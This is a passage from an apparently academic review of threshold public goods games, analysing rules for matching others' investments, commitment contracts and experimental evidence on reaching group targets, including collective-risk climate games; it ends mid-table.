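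The theoretical case for matching the average is weaker here than in the linear game, where it rested on norm-proofness and payoff consistency. In the threshold example, no reaction function has both properties. If the others invest either 4 each or 5 each, they reach the target without the player, so the player's payoff is 8 minus the player's own investment. Payoff consistency therefore requires the same response in both cases. But if the norm is "invest 4 if all the others invest at least 4, and otherwise nothing", only a response of 4 earns the player as much as conforming would, because a lower response stops the project and a response of 5 wastes a unit. The corresponding norm for 5 requires a response of 5.

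### Overshooting the target

In the linear game, a contract can safely pick the highest fixed point, because everyone prefers it. With T = 12, the same contract would make all four players invest 5 units each. They would raise 20 units, waste 8 and earn 3 each instead of 5.

Following the rule is then no longer an equilibrium. A player who commits to investing 3 lowers the highest fixed point to 3 each, which raises everyone's payoff to 5. Under Gudmundsson and Hougaard's proposed contract, each player's deposit limits what that player can invest, so one player can bring this about by depositing only 3 units. The contract could instead pick the lowest fixed point that reaches T.

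A two-player game has the same problem. In the recycling task that Chessa and colleagues designed, each participant sorts 56 items, and the pair must recycle 84 in total. Two people who commit to matching each other could settle on recycling 42 items each, which meets the target exactly, or 56 each, which exceeds it by 28.

Other proposed mechanisms also favour high investment. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) describes one that selects the largest set of contributions compatible with everyone's conditions. The paper's efficiency results assume that players always prefer to contribute less themselves. This assumption fails in the threshold example, because if the others each invest 3, a player who cuts back from 3 to 2 loses the benefit of 8.

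In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) tested this mechanism with learning agents in a simple climate game without a threshold. The agents sometimes cut emissions by more than was optimal. To prevent this, the researchers added a version in which each agent ranks its offers, so that an additional offer can lower the outcome as well as raise it.

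Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, avoids the bias towards high investment by choosing at random among the compatible outcomes. Players then revise their offers, and the process converges to an outcome in which no player can be made better off without making another worse off. The proof covers games in which more investment by others never hurts a player and in which everyone would prefer some other outcome to a bad equilibrium. The threshold example meets both conditions. There, the process would converge to one of the 125 exact splits, which would eliminate waste, but the investments could still be 5, 5, 2 and 0.

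### When the threshold does not divide equally

If T is 13 instead of 12, four players who follow the rule waste some of their investment even at the best fixed point. They all invest the same amount, so their total is a multiple of four, and the lowest multiple that reaches 13 is 16. Each invests 4 and gets 4.

An exact split of 4, 3, 3 and 3 would give one player a payoff of 4 and the others 5, leaving three players better off and nobody worse off. But this split is not a fixed point, because the player investing 4 sees the others each investing 3 and, under the rule, would also invest 3. The group would then be one unit short of the threshold.

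In general, the lowest successful total is T/n, rounded up, multiplied by n, so the waste is at most n − 1 units. This matters little if the units are small. Changing how the players round would not help, because any monotone rule that all four share leads to equal investments.

Players can reach the exact split by making different commitments. Investments of 4, 3, 3 and 3 are a fixed point if one player always invests 4 and the other three follow the rule, and none of the four can then gain by changing their commitment. But someone has to volunteer for the larger share and risk losing 4 if the others don't follow the rule.

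### Where the rule loses money

In the linear game, the rule is safe because every unit invested returns something, even if the group invests very little. Below a provision threshold, invested units return nothing, so without a refund, a player who follows the rule loses money whenever the others' total is between 3 and 8. This is the case for 125 of the 216 combinations of investments they could choose.

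In some of these cases the player could have saved the project. If the others invest 3, 3 and 2, the rule prescribes 2, and the group misses the target with a total of 10. Investing 4 would have secured the good and given the player a payoff of 4 instead of −2. The prescribed investment is too high for a player who wants to avoid a loss and too low for the group to reach the target.

With a full refund, a player who follows the rule cannot lose as long as V is at least as large as the most the player might invest, which is 5 here. If V were 4, the good would still be worth more than it costs (16 against 12), but a player who matched three investments of 5 would lose 1. The partial refunds that Feige allows reduce the losses without removing them. If players get half their investment back, someone who matches three investments of 2 loses 1 instead of 2. When the others invest 3, 3 and 2, the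 rule prescribes too little to reach the threshold, whatever the refund.

Adjusting round by round is even worse. In the earlier example, the players' starting investments of 5, 3, 2 and 2 added up to exactly T = 12. One round later the total was one unit short, and the players ended at 2 each, with everyone losing 2 units in every round.

The same happens to every unequal exact split. A player who invested a_i saw the others invest 12 − a_i, so the next total is

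$$\sum_i \left\lfloor \frac{12 - a_i}{3} \right\rfloor = 16 - \sum_i \left\lceil \frac{a_i}{3} \right\rceil,$$

where the upper half-brackets mean rounding up. This equals 12 only if every investment is a multiple of 3, which for investments of at most 5 that add up to 12 means 3 each. In the linear game, rounding down costs the group a few units. Here it can cost the whole benefit in the very next round.

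### Matching only when it completes the project

A simple repair is to match only if the resulting total reaches the threshold. With S as the others' total, this gated rule is

$$G(S) = \begin{cases} \left\lfloor \dfrac{S}{n-1} \right\rfloor & \text{if } S + \left\lfloor \dfrac{S}{n-1} \right\rfloor \ge T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the player invests nothing if the others' total is 8 or less, 3 if it is 9 to 11, 4 if it is 12 to 14, and 5 if it is 15.

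The gated rule is monotone. The total that matching would produce rises with S, so once the player starts to match, no further increase in S can make them stop. The rule is also safe without a refund, because the player invests only when the project succeeds and then gets at least 8 − 5 = 3.

The rule still supports investments of 3 each. If all four players use it, the fixed points are 0, 3, 4 and 5 each, without the loss-making ones at 1 and 2. A player who always invests less than 3 gets nothing from the project. The other three would invest only if each saw the others invest at least 9 in total, and they can't sustain that with such a player in the group.

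Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove a general result consistent with this. Suppose it is an equilibrium for players to invest safely regardless of what the others do, as investing nothing is here. Then safe reaction functions can also support any outcome that makes some players better off and nobody worse off, even investments of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Each player commits to investing an agreed share if the others invest exactly theirs, and nothing otherwise. This would also achieve 4, 3, 3 and 3 when T is 13. But the players must first agree on each player's share, which the gated rule doesn't require.

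The rule's main weakness is that it never makes up a small shortfall. When the others invest 3, 3 and 2, the player invests nothing and gives up a gain of 4. Promising to cover such shortfalls, however, would encourage others to invest less. A single free-rider also stops the project, even though the other three could reach the threshold of 12 by investing 4 each, for a gain of 4 each.

The gated rule doesn't prevent overshooting either, since 5 each is still a fixed point. The rule from the first threshold example, "invest 3 if the others invest at least 9, and otherwise nothing", does prevent it, because its only fixed points are 3 each and 0 each. But it does badly against people who insist on more. If the other three will invest 4 each only when everyone invests at least 4, a player who stops at 3 gets nothing, while one who uses the gated rule gets 4. Stopping at 3 seems better when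 everyone knows T, and the gated rule seems better when others may be aiming higher than necessary.

Both rules require players to react to what the others actually invest. If four players apply the gated rule to the previous round, starting from investments of 5, 3, 2 and 2, they move to 0, 3, 3 and 3, then to 3, 0, 0 and 0, and then all invest nothing. They lose 12 units in total and none after that, whereas under the original rule they would lose 8 units in every later round.

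### Controlling payoffs in a repeated threshold game

Even without binding commitments, a player in a repeated game can influence the others by making their own future cooperation depend on what the others do now. Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao (2021), in *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds*, worked out how a threshold limits this influence. In their game, each of n players invests either a fixed amount c or nothing. If at least m players invest, everyone receives an equal share of the total investment multiplied by r. Otherwise nobody receives anything. The benefit therefore keeps growing as more players invest beyond the threshold, unlike the fixed benefit V in the example.

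Frieswijk and colleagues study zero-determinant strategies, which set a player's probability of investing according to what happened in the previous round. With suitable probabilities, a player can force a linear relationship between their own long-run payoff, π_i, and the average payoff of the others, π_{−i}:

$$\pi_{-i} = s\,\pi_i + (1-s)\,l.$$

A generous strategy sets l to the payoff everyone gets when all invest. If the group does worse than that, the others' shortfall is only a fraction s of the player's own. An extortionate strategy sets l to 0, the payoff when nobody invests, so the others gain only a fraction s of what the player gains. Lowering s makes a generous strategy more generous and an extortionate strategy more extortionate.

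The threshold determines how low s can be. A generous strategy exists only if

$$s \ge 1 - \frac{n-m+1}{r(n-1)},$$

and an extortionate one only if s is at least 1 − n/(r(n − 1)) and also greater than (m − 2)/(n − 1). For four players and r = 1.6, which gives the usual return of 0.4 per unit, the limits are as follows.

| Investors needed | Lowest s for a generous strategy | Lowest s for an extortionate strategy |
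|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.583 | just above 0.333 |

Raising the threshold from two investors to three therefore limits both generous and extortionate strategies. It limits generosity because every investor loses c when the player invests and the group is still one investor short. The more of the other players have invested, the less the player can shield them from this failure. The threshold limits extortion only when r is below n/(n − m + 1).

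Frieswijk and colleagues also analyse a snowdrift game, in which the benefit is fixed and those who shovel share the cost. The threshold does not affect extortion in this game, but it again limits generosity. With four players and a benefit twice the total cost, the lowest s for a generous strategy rises from 0.64 to 0.85 when the group needs three shovellers instead of two.

Once there is a threshold, a player can't fix the others' average payoff at a chosen level in either game. No zero-determinant strategy can force exactly equal payoffs when the game has a finite expected length. Four players who follow the floor-of-average rule get equal payoffs only because they all follow it, so one player who follows it in a group of strangers can't force the same result.

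### All-or-nothing projects

In many threshold projects, people can't choose how much to give. In a model that the economists Palfrey and Rosenthal introduced in 1984, each of n players either joins at a cost x or stays out, and everyone receives a benefit of 1 if at least w players join. In this model, the floor-of-average rule means joining only if everyone else does. Suppose there are three players, at least two must join, and x is 0.5. Three people who follow the rule can all join and get 0.5 each. The third person's cost is wasted, so the group earns 1.5 instead of the 2 it would earn if only two joined.

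People who want to return kindness would not necessarily join in this way. In *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, Dufwenberg and Patel (2015) add reciprocity to the model. They call an action kind if it gives another player more than the midpoint between the most and the least the actor could have given them. Once two players have joined, the third can't repay them by joining, because that wouldn't change their payoffs, and staying out isn't unkind. Dufwenberg and Patel prove that reciprocity doesn't change the strict equilibria, in which any player would lose by switching. In these, either exactly w players join or nobody does, though a refund removes the equilibrium where nobody joins. So reciprocity in this sense does not produce the wasteful matching that follows from a norm of doing what others do.

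Sharing the cost changes this. If three people join and split the cost that two would have split, each pays a third instead of a half, so the third player can now repay the others by joining. Suppose two of the three players feel strongly reciprocal towards each other and the third is selfish. The only strict equilibrium is then for the two reciprocal players to join. If only one of them joined with the selfish player, the other would want to join too, to reduce the first one's cost. With other patterns of reciprocity, there may be several strict equilibria or none.

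Cost-sharing would also remove the waste from average matching. Suppose the group returns any excess in proportion to each player's investment. In the example with T = 12, if everyone invests 5, each gets 2 back and pays 3. With T = 13 and investments of 4 each, everyone pays 3.25. Undercutting still fails, because the others never settle above the undercutter's own investment, so the undercutter always pays at least a quarter of the cost. With this rebate, it no longer matters which successful fixed point the contract picks.

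Equal shares are harder to find when people differ in what they can give. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (Chen, Tao and Yu, 2021) studies players who either contribute their whole endowment or keep it. If the project succeeds, each player receives their own fraction of the total contributed. A selfish player contributes only if the project would otherwise fail and the reward covers the contribution. In one example, the endowments are 2, 2, 2 and 9, and the threshold is 10, so the project can't succeed without the player who has 9. That player would receive half the total, which is at most 7.5, and so won't contribute.

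Another of their examples has ten players with an endowment of 2 and five with an endowment of 5. The threshold is 12, and each player receives 35% of the total. Six players with 2 units can sustain the project, and so can three players with 5 units, but no equilibrium includes contributors of both kinds. A player with 5 units will contribute only if the total is at least 14.3, and at that total a player with 2 units can drop out without stopping the project.

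Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether any successful equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is easy if each player's reward at the threshold covers their endowment, because a successful equilibrium then exists whenever the endowments add up to at least the threshold. It is also manageable if every group that is just sufficient to reach the threshold has the same number of members.

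An outside sponsor can help by adding a fixed sum to the project or by topping up each contribution by a set percentage. Chen and colleagues show that topping up never has to cost the sponsor more than the fixed sum, because it gives each player a stronger reason to contribute.

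## Experiments with a known threshold

In most experiments, groups that know the threshold reach it more than half the time. One of the first, which van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes published in 1983, had each participant either invest all their money or keep it. According to Feige, who reviewed the experiments published up to about 2016, groups that could not talk beforehand succeeded between 61% and 73% of the time, depending on the threshold. Groups that discussed the choice face to face almost always succeeded, though some had more investors than they needed. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group reached its target when players knew exactly what it was.

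Croson and Marks did a meta-analysis of many such experiments in 2000. They found that groups succeeded more often when the step return was higher, when players got a full refund after a failure and when players could communicate. The communication result is weak because it rests on two treatments, both from the 1983 experiment. Groups succeeded less often when they were larger or when players had an all-or-nothing choice. Croson and Marks found no significant effect of rebates, of identical players or of the ratio of the threshold to the group's total endowment.

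### What makes success more likely

Feige explains several of these effects with a simplified game in which each player either invests an equal share of the threshold, T/n, or invests nothing. Without a refund, investing pays only if everyone else is likely enough to invest too. If each of the others does so with probability q, the player should invest when

$$q^{\,n-1}\, V > \frac{T}{n}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \left(\frac{T}{nV}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

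The fraction T/(nV) is 1 divided by the step return. With four players and a step return of 2, each of the others must be at least 79% likely to invest. This minimum falls to 63% with four players and a step return of 4, and rises to 93% with ten players and a step return of 2. Feige's predicted success rate is the share of possible values of q above the minimum, which is 21%, 37% and 7% in the three cases.

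The model predicts the direction of the effects correctly, but its predicted success rates are far too low. Two recent experiments with four identical players and a step return of 2, described below, had success rates of 75% to 84% in their first ten rounds. Real players seem to trust each other much more than the model assumes. A higher step return doesn't always make groups more successful. When Czap and colleagues raised the benefit and the threshold together in a way that increased the step return, participants invested more but their groups succeeded less often.

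The effect of a refund depends on how high the threshold is and on whether players invest simultaneously. Rauchdobler and colleagues had participants choose an investment for each possible threshold. Without a refund, the success rate fell from 75% at the lowest threshold to 17% at the highest. With a partial refund it fell from 73% to 27%, and with a full refund it was still 55% at the highest threshold. Coats and colleagues found that a refund helped when players invested simultaneously but made no difference when they invested one after another. The last players to invest can see whether their money will complete the project, so they have little need for a refund.

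Feige also reports that, with a full refund, groups do best when the threshold is either a small or a large share of their total endowment. Groups may do well at very high thresholds because players know that the project will fail if any of them holds back.

Rebates return some of the surplus when a group invests too much. In 1998, Marks and Croson tried a rebate in proportion to each player's investment, in a game that already had a full refund. Groups succeeded less often with the rebate than without it. Feige suggests that players had less reason to keep to the norm when overpaying cost them less. Marks and Croson also tried using the surplus to benefit all players equally, much as in a linear game. This raised investment and the success rate but also made total investment more variable.

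Larger groups do worse when everyone has to invest. Feltovich and Grossman found this in groups of two to fifteen, with the step return held constant. Bolle (2017) reports in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection* that in a version with two to seven players, about a third invested when they couldn't communicate, whatever the size of the group. If players choose independently at that rate, both members of a pair will invest one time in nine, but all members of a group of four only one time in 81. Extra players help, however, if the number of investors needed stays the same, which is why Offerman and colleagues found that groups of seven succeeded more often than groups of five. Even a group of 100 students succeeded in a classroom game with a full refund, where 40 investors were needed and 47 invested.

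### The equal share as a focal point

In many of these games, players can reach the threshold exactly by each investing T/n. In *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success*, Baranski, Reuben and Riedl (2025) tested how much this helps. They had 188 participants play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with a threshold of 60 points and no refund if the group fell short. In groups with identical players, each player had 30 points and received another 30 if the group reached the threshold. In other groups, two players had twice the endowment or received twice the benefit of the other two.

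Before playing, each participant acted as a neutral arbitrator and chose the investments for another group. Of the participants in groups of identical players, 93% chose 15 points for each player. Participants in the unequal groups disagreed about what was fair. Some wanted everyone to invest 15, some wanted the advantaged players to invest 20 and the rest 10, and others wanted the advantaged players to invest 30 and the rest nothing, which would equalise earnings.

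| Players in the group | Target reached, rounds 1–10 | Target reached, rounds 11–20 | Exactly reached, rounds 1–10 | Exactly reached, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 75% | 81% | 65% | 76% |
| Unequal endowments | 53% | 58% | 28% | 40% |
| Unequal benefits | 45% | 62% | 14% | 42% |

Groups of identical players reached the target more often and with less waste than unequal groups. In the last ten rounds, 92% of their successes came from all four investing 15. Once they had done so, they did it again in the next round 93% of the time. Players in unequal groups initially chose a fair-looking amount about as often as those in equal groups, but they followed different ideas of fairness. In the first round, all four members followed the same one in only 3% of these groups.

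Unequal groups recovered from failure about as often as equal ones, roughly a third of the time compared with a quarter for equal groups. They mainly had trouble staying successful. After a success, they succeeded again about 76% of the time, compared with 93% for equal groups. In an older comparison without a refund, Bernard and colleagues found a similar gap, with success rates of 78% for identical players, 55% for unequal endowments and 53% for unequal benefits.

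When endowments differed, the most common outcome was for the richer players to invest 20 each and the poorer ones 10 each. Players following the floor-of-average rule would not repeat these investments. A richer player would see the others invest 20, 10 and 10 and cut back to 13, while a poorer one would see 20, 20 and 10 and go up to 16. The total would fall to 58, two points short of the target. But Baranski and colleagues found that unequal groups that had reached any of the fair splits repeated it 91% of the time. Players who settle on 20 and 10 could still be matching the share of their endowment that others invest, since each invests a third of their own endowment.

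Inequality can also arise from how the group divides its rewards. Bouma, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing group contract design using a threshold public goods experiment*, compared two distribution rules among unequal players. They designed the experiment with the Dutch association of agri-environmental farmer collectives and recruited participants first at a university and then at a farm management training centre, where participants more closely resembled the farmers who would work under such contracts. The distribution rule affects which investments are worth making and which seem fair, so varying it can test how players respond to incentives and fairness. Testing whether players match the average also requires varying what the others invest.

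### Rules that ask for more than the threshold

In an experiment by Guillen and colleagues, five players had to raise 31 units in whole numbers, so they couldn't split the amount equally. Investment collapsed towards zero. The experiment had no comparison group with a threshold divisible by five, so the lack of an equal split may not have been the cause.

Grund and Monschau (2025), in *Facing Inflated Rules*, compared a threshold that group members could split equally with one they couldn't. In their experiment, 220 participants played 20 rounds in 55 groups of four, with 10 tokens each per round and no refund. The threshold was 20 for some groups, so each member could invest 5, and 22 for others, which four players can't split equally in whole tokens. Each player's benefit was half the threshold, which kept the step return at 2.

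In the first ten rounds, groups reached the threshold 84% of the time when it was 20 and 81% when it was 22. But they hit 20 exactly in 42% of rounds and 22 exactly in only 21%. So groups can reach a threshold that can't be split equally, but they usually overshoot it. Matching the average would also overshoot 22, giving a total of at least 24.

Before the last ten rounds, most groups received a message asking each member to invest a particular amount. Members faced no penalty for ignoring it. The requests added up to the threshold in some groups and exceeded it in others, which Grund and Monschau call an inflated rule.

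| Threshold | Amounts requested | Rounds in which the group hit the threshold exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 84% |
| 22 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 87% |
| 20 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 47% |
| 22 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 23% |
| 22 | None | 32% |

Groups succeeded about as often with an inflated rule (93% of the time) as with an exact one (94%). Participants were about 18 percentage points less likely to invest the requested amount when the rule was inflated, but enough of them complied that groups overshot the threshold in 58% of rounds. It is unclear whether the messages themselves increased success. The success rate rose by 10 percentage points both in groups that received a message and in groups that didn't, possibly because everyone made a fresh start after round ten.

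The second row of the table shows that players can sustain an unequal split if someone proposes it. After each round, participants saw the group's total, from which they could work out the average of the others' investments. That average would be 5.33 for a player investing 6 and 5.67 for one investing 5. If they had all followed the floor-of-average rule, everyone would have invested 5 in the next round and the group would have missed its target by 2 tokens. Instead, these groups hit the target exactly 87% of the time, so most participants were evidently keeping to the split they had been given.

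This doesn't rule out matching in groups without such a message. The first ten rounds were a natural place to look for it, but Grund and Monschau's regressions cover only how participants' investments affected their own earnings and what made them follow the rule. They don't relate a player's investment to the others' earlier investments.

### A recycling task in virtual reality

Chessa and colleagues gave 94 pairs five minutes to complete a recycling task. Participants earned €0.20 for each item they put in the general waste bin and €0.10 for each item they recycled correctly. If the pair correctly recycled at least 84 items, each partner received €10, and anyone who disposed of all 56 items received another €3. Before the task, half the pairs had met as avatars and sorted shells and fish together without speaking.

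The pairs who had met earned €33.01 on average, compared with €28.91 for the others. On average, participants who had met put 0.8 more items in the general bin and correctly recycled one more item, but these differences are worth only about €0.50 per pair. The rest of the €4.10 gap must come from the bonuses, probably because more of the pairs who had met reached the target. Their estimated odds of reaching it were about twice as high, although that difference was not statistically significant. Chessa and colleagues instead attribute the gap to less wasted effort above the threshold.

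The paper also undervalues the equal split, in which each partner recycles 42 items. It lists earnings of €26.40 for a player who recycles 28 items while the partner recycles 56, but its formula gives €21.40. With this correction, every split that totals exactly 84 items earns the pair €40 if both clear their rooms, so the equal split is as good as any other.

Participants played only once and could not see their partner's choices during the task, so they could match only what they expected the partner to do. To find out whether anyone was matching, Chessa and colleagues would have had to ask participants what they expected, or show them different amounts of recycling by the partner.

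### Matching, equal shares or filling the gap

Direct tests of matching in threshold games are scarce. None of the experiments above had participants fill in a contribution table for different investments by the others. Fallucchi and colleagues collected such tables, but for games without a threshold. The usual results can't show whether participants match, because three different rules predict the same behaviour in a successful group. In the earlier example with four players, T = 12 and V = 8, the rules prescribe the following investments.

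| The others invest | Match the average, rounded down | Invest an equal share | Fill the gap if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

All three rules prescribe investing 3 when the others invest 3 each. A group that settles at 3 can succeed for many rounds without revealing which rule its members follow.

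Rounds in which a group misses or overshoots the target are more informative. Suppose the investments are 3, 3, 3 and 2, one unit short of the target. If everyone then matches the average of the others' last investments, the total falls to 9. If everyone invests an equal share of the target, it rises to 12, and if everyone fills the gap, it rises to 15, because the three players who invested 3 each add the missing unit.

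Baranski and colleagues report that groups of identical players who had overshot went straight to 15 points each 45% of the time. If a group had invested 15, 15, 15 and 20, the player at 20 would return to 15 under any of the three rules. The other three would go up to 16 if they were matching, go down to 10 if they were filling the gap, and stay at 15 only if they were aiming for an equal share. The move straight to 15 therefore favours the equal share, but there were only about 20 such cases. After a failure, 75% of these groups failed again, which could reflect matching at a low level or players giving up.

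Baranski and colleagues use regressions to test whether a player repeats an investment after different kinds of group outcome. The results show how stable investments are, but not whether players who change their investment move towards the average of the others' investments.

Some evidence supports gap-filling when people can see how much is missing. Bolle cites three experiments with sequential decisions in which players invested more often when their own choice was more likely to decide the outcome. Players who match the average would not take this likelihood into account. Other evidence suggests that the average may matter too. In a game with several thresholds, Hashim and colleagues raised average investment by giving feedback only to selected players, such as those who had invested less than the group average. These players may have been catching up with the others or responding to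 being singled out.

All-or-nothing games are less useful for telling the rules apart. In Bolle's experiments with groups of four, the threshold ranged from one to four investors. When all four had to invest, about 75% of players did so if they were nearly identical, and more than 90% if they clearly differed. The three rules again agree when all four are needed, because under each rule a player invests if the other three do.

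Bolle fitted a statistical model to all the games and estimated that 50% to 65% of players followed an equilibrium that treated players as equally as possible, while 10% to 30% chose the most efficient one. Another 10% to 20% always invested, and about 5% never did. In this model, fairness seems to matter more to most players than efficiency does. But the model includes no type of player who responds to what the others did in the last round, so it can't be used to estimate how many people match others' investments.

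A contribution table would be a much better test. In the example, it would have 16 rows, one for each total the other three could invest, from 0 to 15. The procedure could otherwise be the one Fischbacher and colleagues used. A matcher's entries would rise steadily, an equal-share player's would stay at 3, and a gap-filler's would jump from 0 to 5 and then fall back to 0.

Rows 6 and 12 would be especially revealing because no investment can help the group when the target is out of reach, as at 6, or when the others have already met it, as at 12. A player who follows the gated rule would invest nothing at 6 but 4 at 12, while one who matches only when it helps the group would invest nothing in either row. Repeating the table with computerised groupmates would show how much of any remaining matching comes from misunderstanding the game.

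## Experiments where missing the target risks a loss or the threshold is uncertain

When players invest towards a single target over several rounds, they can see the group's progress and respond to it. A slow start helps to distinguish matching from gap-filling, because matching keeps investment low while gap-filling raises it.

### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008 to imitate the problem of preventing dangerous climate change. Each of six players starts with €40 and invests €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, after seeing what everyone invested in the previous round. The target is €120, half of the group's money. If the group reaches it, players keep whatever they haven't invested. Otherwise, they lose these savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game, and they know this probability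 from the start.

The table shows what a player can expect to earn, on average, for three totals.

| Chance of loss | Nobody invests | Group invests €120 | Group invests €118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | €2.03 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €10.17 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | €18.30 |

Wicker (2025) reports in *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics* that half of the groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, but only 10% did when it was 50%. At a 50% chance of loss, players who invest €20 each to reach the target expect to earn no more than if nobody had invested. At a 10% chance of loss, both the group and each player do best by investing nothing. Participants still invested a considerable amount. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) suggest in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* that this may be because the framing of the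 game implied that they should.

Many groups facing a high risk narrowly missed the target. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) call this the worst possible outcome. If a group falls short of the target, its investments leave the players with less to keep and do nothing to reduce the risk. A group that stops at €118 has invested almost the full target amount but faces the same 90% chance of loss as a group that invested nothing.

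Matching can lead to this result. Suppose all six players intend to invest €2 per round, which would bring them to €120, but one of them invests nothing in the first round. From then on, everyone matches the average of the others' last investments, rounded to the nearest €2. The five who invested see an average of €1.60 and invest €2 again. The sixth sees an average of €2 and also invests €2. Everyone keeps investing €2 after that, but the group never makes up the missing €2 and ends at €118. If the players round down instead, the five invest nothing in the second round, everyone has stopped by the third, and the group raises only €12.

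One player could bring the first group to the target by investing €4 in a single later round. Each of the others would see an average of €2.40 and continue to invest €2. If missing the target carries a 90% chance of loss, this extra €2 would raise each player's expected earnings from about €2 to between €18 and €22. So a group of matchers needs at least one member who looks at the total as well as the average.

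### What evolves when players respond to earlier investment

Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated how strategies evolve in this game when players respond to the group's total so far. For each round, a player's strategy has a trigger level and two amounts, one to invest if the total has reached that level and one to invest if it hasn't. These strategies can describe people who invest more when others have invested a lot, as a conditional cooperator would, or people who invest more when the group has fallen behind.

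At high risk, the simulated groups reached the target more than 80% of the time. The most successful players invested nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in the second, and they quickly displaced players who invested a fair share in every round. Under the rules of the 2008 experiment, investing nothing for five rounds and then €4 in each of the remaining five adds up to exactly €20, the fair share. According to Hilbe and colleagues, this works because players who have invested nothing by halfway can no longer pay more than their fair share, so the others can't count on them to cover a shortfall.

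A player who matches the previous round's average does badly in such a group. If the other five wait until round six to invest, the matcher invests nothing in that round because the others invested nothing in round five. The matcher then invests €4 in each of the last four rounds, for a total of €16, and the group ends at €116. If all six players match and nobody invests in the first round, nobody invests in any later round.

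Hilbe and colleagues show the same difficulty in a game with two players and two rounds. Each player can invest half of their endowment in each round, and the pair needs two of these investments to reach the target, which equals one player's endowment. An early investor invests in the first round only. A conditional cooperator waits and invests in the second round if the other player invested in the first. A wait-and-see player also waits, but invests in the second round only if the other player did not invest in the first.

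| | Early investor | Conditional cooperator | Wait-and-see player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investor | Target reached | Target reached | Missed |
| Conditional cooperator | Target reached | Missed, nobody invests | Missed |
| Wait-and-see player | Missed | Missed | Target reached |

Conditional cooperators in this game invest only after someone else has, so two of them together achieve nothing. Early investors do well when there are enough conditional cooperators, and in the simulations they made up most of the population at intermediate risk. At higher risks, investment moved towards the second round. In the model, early investment gets conditional cooperators to join in. Once most players cooperate, they learn to wait because late investors are harder to exploit.

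In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described a more gradual form of matching, in which two parties who don't trust each other can divide a large payment into small ones, so that each can test the other's good faith while risking little. If everyone did this in the collective-risk game, investment would be spread evenly over the rounds. In Hilbe and colleagues' larger simulations, some early investment always persisted, but most investment came late. Groups were more likely to reach the target when they played more rounds, especially at intermediate risk, and larger groups did worse.

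Participants in the 2008 experiment also delayed their investments, though less than the simulated players did. They played only once, so they could not learn from earlier games. They may also have responded to individual investments or to the last round, whereas the simulated players saw only the total. The models therefore show which strategies could succeed after long experience, but they are weak evidence about what inexperienced people do.

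Even in the models, waiting isn't always best. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen added enough interest to the common account, investment moved to the first half of the game. When they made the target slightly uncertain, the success rate fell from 95% to 80%, and with more uncertainty it fell to 50%. Players who invested nothing and players who invested more than their share both became more common. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018), another study of the collective-risk game, argues in its title for acting early.

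### How sharply the risk falls

In Milinski and colleagues' game, the risk disappears all at once when the group reaches €120. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, worked out what happens when the risk falls more gradually. In their model, n players each invest once. Let c be the fraction of the endowment that everyone invests, and q(c) the probability that they keep the rest. A player has no reason to make a small change when

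$$\frac{q'(c)}{q(c)} = \frac{n}{1-c}.$$

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of keeping one's savings as the group's average investment rises. The right side grows with n because one player's extra investment raises that average by only 1/n as much. The risk therefore has to fall more steeply in larger groups to make investing worthwhile.

If the risk falls linearly from certain loss when nobody invests to no risk when everyone invests everything, then q(c) = c and the equilibrium is c = 1/(n + 1). Six players with €40 each would invest about €5.70 each and expect to keep about €4.90. The group would do best if each player invested €20, which would leave each with an expected €10. With an S-shaped curve and five players, Hagel and colleagues find an equilibrium at 44% of the endowment and a social optimum at 72%. With a curve twice as steep, the equilibrium rises to 63%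 and the optimum falls to 64%.

A sharp threshold thus gives selfish players a reason to invest, which is largely what matching does in the linear game. Matching adds more when the risk falls gradually. If the other five players had committed to the floor-of-average rule, the sixth player would lower their investments by cutting back. The sixth player would then do best by investing half of the endowment, which is also the social optimum, provided the group settles at the best fixed point.

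### When nobody knows the threshold

Uncertainty about the threshold has a similar effect to a gradual risk curve, because an extra euro only slightly raises the chance of success. Dannenberg and colleagues tested this with 180 students in Magdeburg. They changed the six-player game so that a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its savings for certain, and so that players could propose a non-binding group target before rounds one and six.

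In ten groups, players knew that the threshold was €120. In another ten, it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. In the last ten, players knew the range but not the probabilities. Before the game, a participant who didn't know the purpose of the task distributed 52 balls among the 13 possible thresholds, and a draw from these balls after the game set the threshold.

Suppose the other five players each invest €20 over the whole game. With a known threshold of €120, a player who matches them keeps €20, while one who invests nothing keeps €4. When 13 thresholds are equally likely, the matching player expects €11.70 and the free-rider €20.60. Matching then earns less than free-riding, as in the linear game. Selfish players can sustain a total of at most €40 under this uncertainty, while the best total for the group is €100, which gives it a 46% chance of success.

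| | Threshold known | Probabilities known | Probabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
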